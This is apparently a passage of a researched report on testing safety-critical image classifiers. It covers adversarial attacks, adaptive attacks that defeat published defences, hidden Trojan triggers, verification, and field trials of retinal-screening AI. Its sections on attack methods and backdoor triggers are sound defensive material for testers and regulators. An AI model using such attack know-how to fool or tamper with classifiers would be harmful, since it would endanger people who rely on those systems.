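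Testers cannot try every allowed change to an image, so they find upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 scenes of a blocked level crossing. In 300 of them, either the classifier is wrong from the start or an attack changes its label to "clear", so the robust accuracy is at most 70%. In 550 others, a mathematical proof shows that no allowed change can alter the correct label, so the robust accuracy is at least 55%. The remaining 150 scenes are undecided, and better attacks or proofs could narrow the range by settling some of them.

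### What an attacker can change and know

Before running any attack, testers write a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they can change and by how much. At the level crossing, one attacker might want a "clear" label while a car is on the tracks, which could cause a collision. Another might want a "blocked" label for an empty crossing, to stop the trains. A classifier that resists one of these attacks may still fail against the other.

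Attackers also differ in what they can tamper with. An insider with access to the video feed can alter the picture itself, someone with access to the training pictures can alter those, and anyone with a printer can stick a pattern on a car. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, a US defence research programme on such attacks, described all these routes to Federal News Network and compared the attacks to "camouflage for machines".

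The programme's call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and all its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in pictures and see the output. In a blind attack, the attacker has neither kind of access and has to hope that a picture that fools another classifier also fools this one. A laboratory should normally test with full knowledge, even if most real attackers would have less, because details of the model can leak and a blind attack can get past a defence that relies only on keeping the model secret.

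To limit the size of a change, testers need a way to measure it. L∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel, which testers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures, but changing every value by 1/255 gives 0.004 on L∞ and 1.52 on L2. A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a figure for robust accuracy is meaningless without the measure and the limit.

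### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Most white-box attacks use the classifier's parameters to calculate which small changes to the image would lower the score of the correct label. A defence can disrupt this calculation without making the classifier more robust. For example, if the system rounds every brightness value, a tiny change has no effect unless it changes the rounded value, so the calculation doesn't show the attacker which changes to make. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but this attack doesn't find them. The test then gives an upper limit on the classifier's robustness that is correct but far too high.

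Researchers have often made this mistake. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on disrupting the attacker's calculation. The three researchers designed new attacks that overcame six of these completely and one partly. By 2020 most people who published defences knew that they had to adapt their attacks to the defence they were testing, and many thought they had. Florian Tramèr and three colleagues still got past all 13 published defences they examined that year.

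The testers therefore have to know how a defence works, which means that the developer has to explain it to them. Some results should also make them suspect that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- An attack with full knowledge fools the classifier less often than one without.
- Accuracy stays the same when the attacker may make larger changes.
- Accuracy stays high even when the attacker may change anything, although the attacker could then replace a blocked scene with an empty one.

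Testers should also combine the results of different attacks scene by scene, counting a scene as vulnerable if any attack fools the classifier. If one attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 scenes and another on 250, with 100 scenes in both groups, then 450 scenes are vulnerable. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 55%, whereas using only the first or second attack would give an upper limit of 70% or 75%.

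The success of an adapted attack depends on the skill of the people who design it, so two laboratories may get different figures for the same classifier. The crossing project could run a fixed set of attacks on every version so that the versions can be compared, then give specialists full access and a few weeks to find more damaging attacks.

### How GARD organised its tests

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced GARD in February 2019. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a machine-learning system read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked only against the attacks they were designed for. GARD had three goals: a theory of why such systems are vulnerable, defences against whole classes of attack, and a way to test defences in realistic situations.

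The programme was to run for 48 months, with several teams building defences and one building the test framework. Intel led one of the defence teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Intel Labs later published their code. No organisation could have contracts for both defences and the test framework, and a separate government evaluator devised the test situations and ran the evaluations. This division of work would suit the crossing project too, because it keeps the people who design the attacks independent of those who want the defence to work.

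DARPA (2021) released a set of public tools and named five organisations that had produced it together. Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, an interview with Draper, describes who the tools were for and much of who did what:

- **IBM** supplied the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences for developers. It existed before GARD, and the programme extended it.
- **Two Six Technologies** looked after Armory, a platform on which test teams can run the same attacks repeatedly. It uses ART for many of them.
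- **MITRE** made datasets and test scenarios.
- **Google Research** wrote tutorials and a collection of "test dummies", which are defences with known faults.
- **The University of Chicago** also contributed, but DARPA did not specify its part.

The test dummies could be especially useful to a small public laboratory. If its staff can't break a defence that is known to be breakable, their failure to break the developer's defence is very weak evidence that it works.

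#### Scenarios

Armory's *Scenarios* sets out the task, the attacker's aim and access, the measures and a simple defence for each test. In the basic image-classification scenario, an attacker digitally alters pictures from one of several datasets to cause either any wrong label or a particular one. The scenario allows black-box, white-box and adapted attacks.

GARD's researchers found a way to test physical attacks without printing every pattern or simulating the whole scene. They photographed real scenes containing green panels and recorded the lighting. Testers can then insert any pattern into the panel by computer, with roughly the shading it would have had on paper. One such dataset has over 1,000 pictures, but they show only 15 scenes from different distances, heights and angles. The crossing team could photograph a car with a green panel on its side in the same way, but would need many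 more than 15 scenes.

GARD's call limited the programme to published attacks and excluded inventing new ones from the teams' work. This made the research easier to share and reduced the risk of helping attackers. It also conflicts with the lesson of 2018 and 2020, because testing a new defence may require an attack that nobody has published. The testers could partly solve this problem by adapting published attacks to each scenario.

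#### Scores and targets

GARD's main score is the share of lost accuracy that a defence restores:

(M − P) / (N − P)

N is the accuracy without an attack, P the accuracy under attack without a defence, and M the accuracy under attack with the new defence. A perfect defence scores 1. A further score, (M − P) / (B − P), compares the new defence with an existing one, where B is the accuracy under attack with the existing defence.

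According to Armory's figures, a classifier of aerial photographs labelled 93% of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 23% when an attacker added a patch and to 6% when the attacker applied one fixed pattern to whole pictures. GARD's target for image defences was a score above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. For the whole-picture attack, those scores correspond to accuracies of about 32%, 67% and 89%.

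The third phase also required an improvement of more than three times over the existing defence. This is impossible if the existing defence already restores more than a third of the lost accuracy, since no defence can restore more than all of it. A regulator who borrows the formula should therefore set the target to suit the existing defence and the attack used in the test. A weak attack also raises M, which makes any defence look good.

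#### Measured results

Armory's public tables also cover systems that locate objects and so aren't strictly classifiers. *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021) gives results for overhead photographs, *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* for simulated streets, and *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* for following a pedestrian in simulated video. In each case the attacker inserts a patch into the picture, and the defence tries to blur the patch's pattern by compressing the image or video. All scores run from 0 to 1.

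| System | No attack, no defence | No attack, compression | Attack, no defence | Attack, compression | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead photographs | 0.284 | 0.232 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 100 |
| Streets, with colour and depth | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 20 |
| Pedestrian in video | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 20 |

By GARD's formula, compression scores about 0.11, 0.18 and 0.05 here, well below even the first-phase target. In the overhead photographs, it lowers the score without an attack more than it raises the score under attack, so it would improve the average only if more than about two-thirds of all pictures were attacked. With 20 test items, the smaller differences may well be due to chance.

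In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, which uses the pictures with green panels, the stronger attack made the system report the attacker's chosen object in 99 of 100 tests, both with and without compression. For one attack on the street scenes, Armory gives no result with compression when the system had only a colour camera, because compression blocked the calculation the attack relied on. Armory was right to leave this result out, since a high figure might have reflected a failed attack.

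These results are baselines and don't show whether the defences that GARD's teams built met the programme's targets. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes a DARPA official saying in 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but such defences can still fail often.

#### What outlived the programme

GARD was due to end in 2024. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for it for that financial year and nothing for the next. According to DefenseScoop, DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Armory continued as a new library, funded by the US Army through JATIC, the Pentagon's programme for shared test software, while development of the original code stopped.

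Testing tools and habits have thus lasted better than any single defence. Draper hoped that a community of developers would keep producing new defences as attacks improved, and did not expect any of them to be "perfect forever". He also regretted that theory lagged behind practice. Cryptographers can calculate how much security a longer key adds, but nobody can do the equivalent for a classifier.

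### Hidden triggers

A Trojan planted during training can stay hidden until the picture contains a certain trigger. The crossing classifier might label every ordinary scene correctly but output "clear" whenever a vehicle has a particular sticker on its roof. A test on 75,000 blocked scenes without the sticker wouldn't expose this, however carefully the laboratory chose them.

Trying every possible trigger soon becomes infeasible. There are 512 black-and-white patterns of 3 by 3 pixels, and each fits into a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in 49,284 places. A computer could try all of these combinations, about 25 million, on one scene in a few days. But in full colour, the same nine pixels can form about 10^65 patterns.

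IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. It first focused on detection, in which a program examines a finished model and estimates whether it contains a Trojan. Later, the teams worked more on mitigation, which means removing or weakening the hidden behaviour while keeping the model useful. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) stresses the value of several defences in case one fails. It describes TrojAI's benchmark datasets as a standard in AI safety research, but says that detecting and removing Trojans is still difficult enough to need more work.

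A buyer could apply mitigation without first knowing whether a model is clean. But mitigation changes the model, so the laboratory would have to repeat the ordinary tests. For defences that filter tampered training data, Armory's tests sensibly compare the filter with a perfect one, which removes exactly the tampered pictures, and with a random one. The random comparison shows whether the filter detects tampering better than chance.

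For the crossing camera, preventing a Trojan is probably cheaper than detecting one. The developer can record where each training picture came from, restrict who may change the files, and give the laboratory a digital fingerprint of the approved version. These measures don't help if the developer started from another company's model that already contained a Trojan. In that case, the regulator would need to ask where the model came from and have a specialist examine it.

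### Proving that a label cannot change

The attacks above can only lower the upper limit on robust accuracy. A program called a verifier can raise the lower limit by checking every allowed change to a picture at once. For each picture, it can return a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input, *x*, and the attacker can set it to anything between −1 and 1. The network calculates a margin, the score for "blocked" minus the score for "clear":

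margin = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The label stays "blocked" as long as the margin is above zero. In bound propagation, the verifier works out the range of values for each part of the network and uses it to work out the range for the next part. Here max(0, x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does max(0, −x). These ranges alone don't rule out both being 1 at once, which would make the margin 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so they can't prove that the label stays "blocked".

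Both parts can't be 1 at the same time, because *x* can't be positive and negative at once. The verifier can discover this by splitting the problem, a method called branch and bound:

1. If *x* is zero or more, max(0, −x) is 0, and the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
2. If *x* is zero or less, max(0, x) is 0, and the margin is again at least 0.5.

The two cases cover every allowed input, so the label can't change. Real networks have thousands or millions of such parts. If 30 of them are uncertain and the verifier has to split on each, there are more than a billion cases to check. Good verifiers avoid many splits by bounding each part with sloping lines instead of fixed ranges, which preserves information about how the parts depend on *x*. In this example, the lines alone would give the correct bound of 0.5.

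*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. Eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won. It combines bounds from sloping lines with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. NeuralSAT from George Mason University came second, and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA List third. The contest had 25 groups of problems, including some on classifiers for small photographs.

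The ranking compares the tools with each other and doesn't measure how much they can prove. The best tool on each group of problems gets 100 points for that group, even if it solved only a few of them. The organisers also set time limits of at most six hours for all the problems in a group. A regulator would want to know what share of its own pictures a verifier can settle for its own classifier. The runway-steering network described earlier had to work on drastically shrunken pictures to make such analysis easier.

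Verifiers can also contain errors. The contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, so a tool needed 15 correct answers to make up for one mistake. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed counterexample only if it worked, so a false proof could go unnoticed if nobody found a counterexample. The crossing project should run its attacks on the "proved" pictures too, because a single success would reveal a fault in the verifier or in the description of the problem.

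Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next contest for July 2026 in Lisbon.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a lower limit for networks that are too large for exact proofs. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and outputs the most common label. If nearly all the copies get the same label, a small change to the original picture can't change which label is most common.

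Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large that change may be. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise. Let pA be the share of all possible noisy copies that get the most common label, and pB the share that get the runner-up. Let z(p) be the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96.

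Suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance *d* on the L2 measure. The radius follows in four steps:

1. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change separates the copies with the most common label from the rest. Only the noise in that one direction then matters, and the boundary lies s × z(pA) away from the picture.
2. Moving the picture towards the boundary by *d* reduces the share pA to the probability that a standard normal variable is below z(pA) − d/s.
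3. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share rises at most to the probability that such a variable is below z(pB) + d/s.
4. The most common label stays ahead as long as z(pA) − d/s is greater than z(pB) + d/s.

Solving for *d* shows that the label can't change if the distance is less than

R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

The system can't try every possible copy, so it estimates pA from a sample, using the same calculation as for a test with no misses. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies of a scene get the label "blocked". With 99.9% confidence, pA is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.9931, and pB is at most 0.0069. The corresponding values of *z* are 2.46 and −2.46, and R is about 1.23.

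A distance of 1.23 allows only small changes to an image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If the change is spread evenly, each value can change by 1.23/√150,528, or 0.0032, which is about 0.8 of one grey level in 255 and too small to see. An attacker can't do much within the limit by concentrating the change either. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1, a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee, and a sticker is far outside it.

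Using more copies raises R only slowly. If all of 10,000 copies agree, R is about 1.6. Adding more noise also raises R as long as the classifier can still recognise the scene, but a standard deviation of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, and a person in a grey coat could easily disappear in that much noise. Running 1,000 copies at a hundredth of a second each takes ten seconds, and the train has to wait for the result.

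*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls the guarantee probabilistic, meaning that it has a small chance of being wrong for each picture. At 99.9% confidence, a test on 3,000 scenes could include about three false certificates on average. The paper also constructs altered pictures that are labelled wrongly but each have a certified region around them. A certificate therefore shows that a label is stable, but testers still need to compare it with the correct label to establish that it is right.

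*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes newer methods that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of different shapes. It also mentions several negative results about smoothing, so more computing power may not remove all of smoothing's limits.

### Robust accuracy on standard pictures

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended classifiers that invites researchers to submit better attacks. *Initial Query*, a test question on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces one of its tables from about 2024. The figures match the ranking for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, under attacks that change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best classifier in the table, trained on 50 million extra synthetic pictures, correctly classified 93.27% of ordinary pictures and 71.07% of attacked ones. Newer defences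 may have done better, and a better attack could lower the 71.07%, which is an upper limit.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified an accuracy of 49% on the larger photographs of ImageNet against changes of less than 0.5 on the L2 measure. Spread evenly over the whole picture, a change of 0.5 is about a third of a grey level per value. The 49% is a lower limit, but it can't be combined with the CIFAR-10 figure to give a range because the pictures, the classifiers and the allowed changes all differ.

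Neither result is close to the crossing camera's limit of 1 miss in 25,000. A crossing classifier has only two labels and its images always show the same place, which may make its task easier. Still, if a regulator required that miss rate under every small change, probably no classifier would pass.

### Are small pixel changes the real threat?

Many engineers doubt that this research matters much in practice. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) found little interest in it among people who build machine-learning systems. Draper told Federal News Network that few attacks were known and most were mischief. In slides for a later programme, DARPA (2025) stated that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The lack of demonstrations was a reason to fund realistic tests, and it doesn't prove that the attacks wouldn't work.

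The objection is even stronger for the crossing. To change every pixel by one level, an attacker needs access to the video feed, and with that access could replace the picture with one of an empty crossing. No classifier, however robust, can protect against this. An attacker without access would find it easier to spray paint on the lens or stick a pattern on a vehicle. Snow and fog will affect the camera every winter, even if nobody attacks it.

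Defenders of the research reply that small changes are a minimum test. Everyone agrees that a change of one grey level shouldn't alter the label, but people disagree about how dirty a lens may be. Testers can also define small changes exactly, repeat the test easily and compare classifiers. Proofs need an exact definition too, and nobody has one for "a car with an odd sticker". If researchers can't protect a classifier against changes that nobody can see, it seems premature to trust it to resist larger ones.

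This reply justifies running the test, but it doesn't make the result a good measure of safety. GARD's call for proposals points out that a defence against changes on one measure can fail against changes on another, so passing the test is weak evidence that a classifier can withstand stickers. Failing it doesn't always disqualify a classifier either, because the worst combination of pixel changes may be so unlikely to arise by chance that it matters only if someone can make those changes on purpose.

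The evidence on more realistic attacks is also thinner. Many tests with patches use systems that locate objects. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences for those systems lag behind defences for classifiers. It attributes the lag to a lack of standard tests, which makes results nearly impossible to compare.

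The crossing project could therefore begin with ordinary computer security, so that the system rejects any picture that didn't come from its own camera. It should then spend most of its testing budget on altered vehicles, covered lenses and patterns that someone could print. Testing small pixel changes would still be worth a few days of computing, mainly to compare versions and find fragile ones.

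Defences can also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the regulator should ask by how much. With the traffic assumed earlier, the limit of 1 miss in 25,000 means one wrong "clear" in a century across all 136 crossings. If a defence raised the ordinary miss rate to 1 in 10,000, there would be 2.5 in a century. The defence would then have to prevent at least 1.5 successful attacks per century to offset the extra misses. For a camera with a well-protected feed, it could be hard to argue that a defence would prevent that many if it works only against invisible changes, and much easier if it also works against stickers.

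## Trying the classifier with the people who will use it

A classifier that passes its laboratory tests still has to work with ordinary staff and cameras, and with people who may not act on its labels. Much of the published evidence on this comes from medicine, where health services and companies have tried many products together. Some of the best-studied products look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. A nurse photographs the patient's eyes, and the classifier labels the patient as needing a specialist or not.

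Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags, or 100% minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, or 100% minus the false alarm rate.

A classifier can miss many more cases outside the laboratory than in it. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested an American system called IDx-DR at ordinary doctors' practices, where it detected 87% of cases. An almost identical version had detected 97% on a laboratory dataset. Part of the drop is due to a stricter comparison in the trial, where the experts who supplied the correct labels saw more than twice as much of the retina as the classifier did.

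The definition of the disease can matter even more. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* cites a Dutch evaluation in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another.

Developers and health services can move from the laboratory to full use in four stages:

| Stage | Images | Who sees the labels | What it can reveal |
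|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective comparison | Stored images from the local service | Researchers | Error rates at each site and for each group, and differences between products |
| Silent running | New images, as staff take them | Researchers | Unusable images, equipment faults and changes in the mix of cases |
| Supervised use | New images | Staff, who check the labels | Delays, workarounds, and how often staff accept wrong labels |
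| Randomised trial | New images, with chance deciding who gets care with the classifier | Staff | Whether people end up better or worse off |

### Comparing products on stored images

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven retinal algorithms on 311,604 images of 23,724 patients. The images came from the Seattle and Atlanta hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which treats former members of the armed forces. The companies delivered locked software on workstations without an internet connection, and none of them had used the images in development. All seven algorithms had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere.

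Compared with the hospitals' original grades, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. The hospitals refer patients with even mild retinopathy, while many health services wait until it is moderate, so some of the algorithms may have been set for a different threshold. But the companies knew the hospitals' threshold in advance. A buyer who installed the least sensitive algorithm without a local test would have missed almost half the cases.

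Experts then regraded 735 visits without seeing the earlier grades. On those visits, the hospitals' own graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%, and six of the seven algorithms were significantly worse on at least one of these measures. For moderate or worse disease, three algorithms did about as well as the graders, who missed no such case in a readable image. One algorithm missed 25.6% of the cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. The published figures fit 11 misses among 43 cases, so the true share could plausibly be between about 15% and 40%, and even 15% would be alarming for a product in clinical use.

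The hospitals also differed in the share of visits that graders found ungradable, which was 16.2% in Seattle but only 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff routinely widened patients' pupils with eye drops, had extensive training and retook poor pictures. An average over both hospitals would therefore mislead either one.

England's diabetic eye screening programme provided a much larger test. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. In use, the systems would sort the images first, and human graders would look only at those from patients the systems flagged. Sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% for disease that needs a referral, and from 95.8% to 99.5% for proliferative disease.

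The most sensitive system saved the least work. The table shows four of the eight systems to illustrate the range. Its last column is calculated from the published totals and covers about 5,600 visits whose images the human graders could not grade.

| System | Visits sent on to human graders | Referable cases missed | Proliferative cases missed | Ungradable visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 73.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | about 84% |
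| EyeArt | 48.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% | about 96% |
| OphtAI | 34.1% | 10.2% | 4.2% | about 56% |
| MONA | 22.8% | 15.8% | 3.2% | about 36% |

MONA would therefore have passed about 3,600 visits as free of disease even though people could not grade the pictures. The software may have been able to read some of them, but the human grades can't confirm this. For the level-crossing camera, the equivalent would be a "clear" label for a scene that a signaller finds too dark to judge.

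Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, on which human graders often disagree too. Among 18,887 cases of referable disease in patients with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 urgent referrals. Reporting errors by severity is useful because two systems with the same miss rate can do very different amounts of harm.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that no system was systematically biased by ethnicity, sex or deprivation for the more serious grades. Some gaps appeared for all referable disease together. One system, DRISTi, detected 91.0% of cases in white patients and 83.9% in black patients. Old age had a larger effect on several systems, probably because cataracts and small pupils make the images worse. MONA's sensitivity was 90.2% for patients under 30 and 76.2% for those aged 75 or over. The human graders' sensitivity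 for serious disease also fell with age.

Stored images cost little to reuse, and every product can be tested on the same ones. But the people who took them expected a human to grade them and followed the working habits of the time. A nurse who knows that software will reject a dark picture may take another, and the stored images don't include those retakes.

### Silent running and the IDx-DR trial

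In silent running, the classifier labels each new image, but staff don't see the labels and care goes on as before, so a wrong label can't hurt anyone. The test also includes current cameras, patients and staff.

The IDx-DR trial came close to testing a classifier with the people who would use it. From January to July 2017, 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy took part at ten doctors' practices. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours' training. They could see whether the software rated a picture good enough, but not whether it had detected disease. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these by majority vote.

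The company, IDx, had discussed the targets with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator for medical devices, before the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded both targets, with a sensitivity of 87.2% against a target of 85% and a specificity of 90.7% against 82.5%. However, the statistical plan only required the trial to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. With 198 diseased patients, a system with a true sensitivity of 80% would have had roughly a one in three chance of meeting the sensitivity requirement.

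The main analysis covers 819 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. Of the other 73, 40 lacked a complete expert grade. If the classifier had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% limit. The software rejected the pictures of the remaining 33, ten of whom had the disease. The observed sensitivity falls to 83% if those ten count as missed, and rises to 88% if they count as detected because the practice would refer them anyway. The higher figure is fairer only if such patients actually see a specialist.

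The excluded patients also differed from the rest. Almost half had a cloudy or ungradable lens, compared with a tenth of those in the analysis. Black participants made up 28% of the people in the analysis but 47% of those excluded. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of these two shares suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. More than half of the exclusions came from the expert examination rather than the classifier, so the gap doesn't establish that IDx-DR fails more often on black patients. It is still a reason to report which patients are excluded from a trial's analysis and at which step.

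A miss rate of 13% is low compared with how much disease goes undetected without the system. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. IDx-DR also detected all 16 cases of proliferative disease. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to give a result without a specialist's review. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, it is now one of three retinal systems with FDA clearance, under the name LumineticsCore. The trial gave good evidence that the system is accurate when ordinary staff operate it, but no doctor or patient in the trial acted on its labels.

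The crossing camera could run for a year without showing its results to signallers, who would check the crossing as they do now. Someone should review every scene where the camera's result differs from the signaller's, and a random sample where both are "clear". The partners also need to decide in advance what to do if the camera detects someone the signaller has missed. If a researcher is watching live, withholding the alarm would be indefensible, but raising it would mean the signaller was no longer working without the camera's help. Reviewing the recordings later avoids this problem.

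### What happens when the software refuses an image

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and some 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google's classifier, which was more than 90% accurate, could in principle give one within ten minutes. Google tried it in 11 clinics in partnership with Thailand's health ministry. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, focusing more on the work surrounding the classifier than on its accuracy.

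The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality pictures and set it to refuse poor ones, a sensible precaution. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't take time off. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected pictures they thought looked healthy, and some wasted time retaking or editing them. Nurses also had to upload the pictures over slow internet connections. One said her clinic had managed only ten patients in the first two hours.

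A classifier that refuses some pictures can leave many cases undetected, even if it is accurate on the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the system refuses the pictures of 200 patients, 20 of whom have it. If it detects 90% of the other 80 cases, it finds 72. If all 20 refused patients with the disease go to a specialist who detects every case, the total is 92. If only half of them go, the total is 82. Whether they go can depend on buses, wages and appointment times.

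Sometimes the system worked very well. One nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Emma Beede, who led the study, called her "unstoppable" with the tool. Google's team began to redesign the routine with local staff, which a laboratory test would have given them no reason to do. For example, they considered whether nurses could use their own judgement in borderline cases.

If the crossing camera refused one scene in five, signallers might start to override it routinely, as one signaller did with the barriers at Helpston. The trial should therefore count overrides as carefully as wrong labels.

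### When a person checks the label

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study, covers 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its results immediately, and a regional specialist reviewed every image as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists then supplied the correct labels. For disease that threatened eyesight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and the reviewing specialists 84.8%, with almost equal specificity.

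If the specialist's reading had always replaced the system's, supervision would have made the screening worse. Referring a patient whenever either reading showed disease would have missed fewer cases but caused more unnecessary referrals. A trial plan has to state how disagreements will be resolved, because "a human checks every result" describes both arrangements. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, notes that the study left open whether instant results have their supposed benefits, such as better attendance at follow-up appointments.

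People can also accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers can measure it in a reader study, in which doctors label a fixed set of images and some of the machine's suggestions are deliberately wrong. A team led by Thomas Dratsch in Cologne did this in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 breast X-rays, using suggested categories that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

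In the main part of the study, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than doctors would tolerate from a real product. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. The effect in a clinic could therefore be smaller, but it could also be larger, since people who see a wrong suggestion once a month have less reason to stay alert than people who see several in an hour.

Automation bias can remove most of the benefit of a human backup. Suppose the crossing camera misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and a signaller who looks at the picture without help notices 90% of those. Together they miss 1 in 10,000. If seeing the word "clear" on the screen means the signaller notices only 20%, they miss 1 in 1,250, which is hardly better than the camera alone. The partners could test this in a simulator by planting wrong labels among many right ones. They could also try having signallers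 record their own judgement before the camera's label appears. This takes a few seconds per train, and it will not help if signallers come to treat it as a formality.

#### Workload

Reducing grading work can create extra work elsewhere. Rudnicka and colleagues estimate that the eight systems would cut the number of visits that need human grading by 26% to 77%. Lee and colleagues valued the three best algorithms in their study at about $15 to $18 per visit if they saved an ophthalmologist's time, and $8 to $9 if they saved an optometrist's. They assumed ten minutes of reading per visit and left out the costs of servers and of connecting the software to the hospitals' systems.

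In the IDx-DR trial, about 65% of participants completed the photography on the first attempt, while almost 20% needed three retries. Nearly a quarter needed eye drops, which can take up to half an hour to work. The retries and drops take up the nurse's and the patient's time, which a calculation based on graders' salaries doesn't include.

A classifier that reduces its users' work can be worthwhile even if accuracy stays the same. The review on diagnosis and management describes a Spanish study of more than 42,000 patients in which general practitioners used a classifier called NaIA-RD to screen for retinopathy. The doctors' sensitivity improved significantly after the tool was introduced. However, this was a before-and-after study, so new training or better cameras in the same period could explain some of the improvement.

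### Randomised trials in breast screening

A randomised trial removes this doubt because chance decides who gets care with the classifier, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Such trials are still uncommon for retinal systems. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, notes that most evidence on these systems concerns diagnostic accuracy and not what happens to patients. American and European approval rules also focused mainly on accuracy when Google tried its system in Thailand.

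In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every breast screening X-ray. For the MASAI trial, a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this routine or to screening with Transpara, a commercial AI system. In the AI group, Transpara gave each X-ray a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

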